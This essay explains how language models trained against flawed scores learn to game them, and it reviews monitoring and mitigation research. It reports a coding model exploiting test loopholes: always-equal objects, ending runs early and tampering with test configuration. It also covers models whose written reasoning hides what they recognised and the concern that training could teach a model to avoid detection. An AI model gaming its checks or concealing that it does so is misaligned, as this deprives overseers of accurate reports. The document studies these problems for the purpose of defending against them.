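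METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a test before release can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or has learned to hide it, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

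## Acting on a predicted gap

If the medical company's audit and its sampled answers both suggest that training will make the assistant less candid, the company could add candour to the score, train less hard against the flawed score, keep a separate check on candour, or use a training method that allows for errors in the score. It will also want a warning if training goes wrong anyway.

### Measuring the missing quality

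Adding candour to the score is the most direct remedy, but training needs a lot of scores. Each 200-step run in the forecasting experiments generated 102,400 answers. At two minutes per answer, doctors would need about 3,400 hours to rate them. A language model would have to do most of the rating, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. More accurate verifiers cost more. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their strong verifier is much more expensive to run than their weak one, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

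Outside evaluators also add new measures slowly. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reports that the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

Measuring one more quality can also increase the pressure on those that remain unmeasured. Take the earlier multitask model with five equally important qualities, λ = 0.8 and square-root returns. The score gives accuracy, completeness and tone their true weights, but omits candour and conciseness:

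| Score | Effort on each measured quality | Effort on candour | Effort on conciseness | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without candour | 32.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.94 |
| With candour | 24.8% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 2.09 |

Adding candour is clearly worthwhile here, although conciseness loses about a quarter of the little effort it had.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a similar shift between ways of cheating. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three deliberate loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, end the test run early, or interfere with the tests' configuration. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests but less than 10% on a complete set of tests.

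By step 180, about 40% of solutions were hacks. The researchers then made three copies of the model, closed a different two of the three loopholes in each copy's tests, and continued training. After 60 more steps, hacks through the remaining loophole made up 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on which loophole was still open. With all three open, hacks levelled off at about 65% of solutions, so closing two loopholes did little to reduce hacking.

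The model had already learned to cheat by then, so closing two loopholes before training might have worked better. Replacing the flawed tests with the complete ones did work, cutting hacks from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But when the flawed tests returned 80 steps after the switch, hacks were back to 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original run took 164 steps to reach that rate. A company that scores candour in one round of training and stops scoring it in the next could quickly lose the improvement.

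### Training less hard

Using a heavier KL penalty and stopping training earlier are close counterparts to Holmström and Milgrom's weak incentives. Both reduce κ, the covariance rule's measure of how strongly training has acted, although the penalty makes little difference early in training.

Suppose the rule predicts that accuracy will rise by 1 point and candour will fall by 0.4. Halving κ halves both changes, so the company still loses 0.4 points of candour for each point of accuracy it gains. While the changes are small, weaker training reduces the loss of candour without improving that ratio. It helps more once the easy gains in accuracy have run out and each further gain lowers candour by a larger amount.

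How much stopping early helps varies widely. In the coding experiment, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Stopping at step 100 would have avoided most of that drop. Stopping at the best point would have helped much less in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier. They report that it later lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench.

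No single stopping point is best for every quality either. If candour falls from the first step while accuracy rises until step 200, the company has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. It can measure this trade-off by having doctors rate samples from several checkpoints. Rating 300 answers from each of 20 checkpoints would take 200 hours, far less than scoring every answer.

### Hidden measures and random audits

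Those ratings stay useful only if the company keeps them separate from training, and even using them to choose between models makes them slightly less reliable. Suppose the company trains 20 equally candid versions, and each version's average rating has a standard error of 0.1 points. The highest rating will then overstate that version's candour by about 0.19 points on average. Doctors would have to rate new answers from the top-rated version to get a fair estimate.

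Secrecy can also change behaviour. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. A worker who also knows how the employer will reward each task can concentrate on the easier one. An *opaque* scheme leaves the worker unsure which task will bring the larger reward.

Suppose the employer will pay £10 an hour for one of the two tasks, chosen at random after the work is done, and the worker has ten hours. Spending all ten on one task brings either £100 or nothing. Splitting them equally brings £50 for certain, which most people would prefer to the gamble. Opaque schemes generally expose the worker to more risk, but Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which these schemes outperform transparent ones and eliminate the loss caused by the worker's private knowledge.

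Their argument depends on the worker disliking risk. Training algorithms usually maximise average reward, so secrecy alone wouldn't lead a policy to spread its effort in the same way. Random audits can still work during training, because if doctors rate the candour of a random 5% of answers and the company multiplies those ratings by 20, the average reward for candour is the same as if they had rated every answer. For a 200-step run, the rating would take about 170 hours instead of 3,400. But the reward becomes much noisier, because most answers get nothing for candour and a few get a lot, so the policy may need more training to learn the same thing.

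Secrecy matters more when an outside evaluator tests a developer's models, because the developer can try to guess what the tests include. Truong and colleagues compare a published list of tasks with a task drawn at random from a private list. A developer who knows the list gains nothing from working on anything else, but one who has to guess will work on every task that might come up, including some the evaluator doesn't have. The evaluator therefore benefits when developers overestimate what it can test. If they know it has no way to test candour, keeping the list private won't lead them to improve candour.

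A private list also becomes less private each time the evaluator uses it. Suppose *F* tasks matter to society and the developer has seen *m* tasks so far, counting repeats. If the developer began with accurate beliefs about how much each task matters, then

$$\text{loss to society}\;\le\;\frac{4B\,m}{m+F}$$

where *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any one task. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so this guarantee is worthless once *m* reaches a third of *F*. With 400 tasks, an evaluator who reveals one per round gets there after 134 rounds, and one who reveals 16 gets there after nine. Revealing more tasks has the advantage of a steadier score, since an average over 16 tasks has about a quarter of the standard error of a single result.

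The evaluator can slow the decline by adding tasks where users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from an existing benchmark, starting with an evaluator who could test only four of eight underlying skills. The loss grew across 200 rounds when the evaluator added no new kinds of task, but rose at first and then fell when the evaluator added them. The simulation involved no real developers, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks are harder for the public to check.

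### Training for the worst plausible reward

If the company knows that its score is unreliable but not exactly what is wrong with it, it could use a method from Liu and colleagues. The method considers every reward function that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy on the original policy's behaviour, and searches for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

The result under that reward is the lower limit on the true gain given earlier: *r* times the proxy gain *g*, minus a penalty that grows with χ², the distance the policy has moved. The method chooses the policy with the highest limit. An invented choice between two policies shows the effect of *r*:

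| Policy | Proxy gain *g* | Distance χ² | Worst case, *r* = 0.9 | Worst case, *r* = 0.7 | Worst case, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1 | 1.5 | +0.59 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Ambitious change | 2 | 10 | +0.73 | −0.35 | −1.12 |

If the proxy is very reliable, the method chooses the ambitious policy. When *r* is 0.7 it chooses the modest policy, and when *r* is 0.5 it keeps the original policy, which scores zero. This is again a weak incentive, but its strength depends on how much the company trusts the score. The weight on the penalty relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, which is 0.48 when *r* is 0.9 and 2.29 when *r* is 0.4.

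Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on a language model. They compared it mainly with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises distance from the original policy. Their method did better in the worst case, as expected since it maximises worst-case reward, and about as well on the true reward. A fairer test used 1,000 random reward functions at each level of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulations. At most levels, their general method had the highest average reward, and its reward varied least.

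Part of the improvement probably came from measuring the distance travelled more accurately, because ORPO also became more robust with the better estimate. In the language-model test, they also tried an *ensemble*, which combines several reward models. It improved the true reward only slightly over the original policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their method.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. After training, it reports the weights that would hurt the policy most, which can point to the feature most at risk. But this version lost much of its advantage when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with features it had not known about in training, such as the political costs that the pandemic proxy omitted. The general version, which needs no list of features, hardly got worse. The second version could identify candour as the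 feature at risk, but it works best when candour is already on its list.

The company would also have to choose *r*, which gives false confidence if it is too high and prevents useful training if it is too low. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on figures from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they say nobody has a principled way to find the best one.

### Signs that a model could game its score

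Even a careful company may choose the wrong remedy, so it needs a way to notice problems during training. Beigi and colleagues looked for a sign that appears before gaming begins. They define PRIME, the abbreviation of their paper's title, as a learned ability with three parts: judging whether a solution really works, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and identifying a loophole that would explain the difference.

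To measure it, they gave each checkpoint the same programs, which all passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, and asked a question about each of the three parts. Two other language models marked the responses from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three parts received at least 4.

In the main coding model, the three abilities appeared at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The PRIME score reached 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking (defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks) began near step 164, 40 steps later.

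PRIME also helped to forecast how much hacking would follow. Across 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, the average hack rates 20 steps later were:

| PRIME score | Current hack rate below 5% | Current hack rate in between | Current hack rate 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Some models that hardly cheated were therefore at greater risk than models that already cheated fairly often. Reading the models' written reasoning would have given a weaker warning, because in about a third of the cases where direct questions revealed that a model recognised a loophole, its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

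The 40-step lead is less useful than it sounds. The pass rate on the complete tests had peaked near step 100, so the model's work was already getting worse when the score reached 0.35. Beigi and colleagues also call that threshold descriptive, meaning they did not set it in advance as a stopping rule.

PRIME shows what a model can do, which may differ from what it will do. After the switch to the complete tests, the score stayed at about 0.73 even though hacking fell to 3%. A company that had repaired its evaluation would get a false alarm if it relied on PRIME alone.

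PRIME can identify a particular loophole. After Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, recognition of the remaining one increased 12 to 17 steps before its use did. But someone first has to know about the loophole and collect examples of it. For the medical assistant, doctors would need a set of overconfident answers that score well. The method has so far been tried only on coding, with known loopholes.

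### When the rubric stops teaching

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for models trained on rubrics, called the *self-internalisation gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The developers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(o_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\Big]$$

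Here *o*ᵢⱼ is one of *K* = 10 answers to prompt *x*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ is the rubric, *n* = 300 is the number of prompts, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.7 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.2. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of stronger judges. Two curves that rise and then level off will often correlate well, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak verifiers, the training reward kept rising until about the end, so it gave no sign that training should stop. The gap revealed the problem without any calls to an outside judge.

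An error of up to 100 steps is still large in a run of about 450. The gap also gives no warning, because developers can recognise a peak only after it has passed.

A more serious problem for the medical company is that the panel used the same rubric as the training verifier, so agreement with the panel doesn't show that the gap responds to qualities the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, so developers relying on it would have continued training. Yet this was the run in which judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model.

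### Stress tests and their errors

The company can also reuse an audit's edits as stress tests during training. It can pad answers from each new checkpoint or delete their important content, then check whether the score responds as it should. This could reveal that the policy now produces kinds of answers on which the original audit never tested the evaluation.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors for six kinds of gaming in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. The detectors check, for example, whether proxy and true reward have stopped moving together or whether an agent's actions have become unusual. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct (*precision*), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the gamed episodes (*recall*).

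Alarms would be less reliable where gaming is rarer. If gamed episodes were a tenth as common relative to honest ones, and the detectors remained as accurate on each kind, only about 27% of alarms would be correct. The paper is also inconsistent about its 2,156 labelled episodes. It calculates recall from them, so some must include gaming, but elsewhere it describes 2,156 episodes as free of gaming.

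Shihab and colleagues report that their remedies reduced gaming by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions, but also reduced performance by 9.1%. They expect worse results in practice, because tasks change, false alarms do damage and agents may adapt to the detectors. Two of the detectors also need the true reward, so a company could use them for candour only if it could already measure candour well enough to monitor it directly.

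### Choosing between the signals

The company could also recalculate the covariance between candour and the reward at each checkpoint. The four signals compare as follows:

| Signal | When it warns | Does it name what is at risk? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated covariance | Before the next stretch of training | Yes, if someone rates that quality | Ratings of new answers |
| PRIME | About 40 steps before sustained hacking, but after true performance peaked | It can name a known loophole | Examples of successful gaming |
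| Self-internalisation gap | Around or after the peak in panel reward | No | The rubric and the policy's own probabilities |
| Automatic detectors | Once gaming appears in behaviour | Only the general kind of gaming | Examples of normal behaviour, and the true reward for some detectors |

The cheap signals are probably most useful for deciding when to pay for expensive ones. If the self-internalisation gap stops closing while the score keeps rising, the company can pause training and ask doctors to compare new answers with the original model's, without showing them the rubric. It should also schedule some of these comparisons in advance, because the gap didn't reveal the problem in the run where the rubric itself was flawed.
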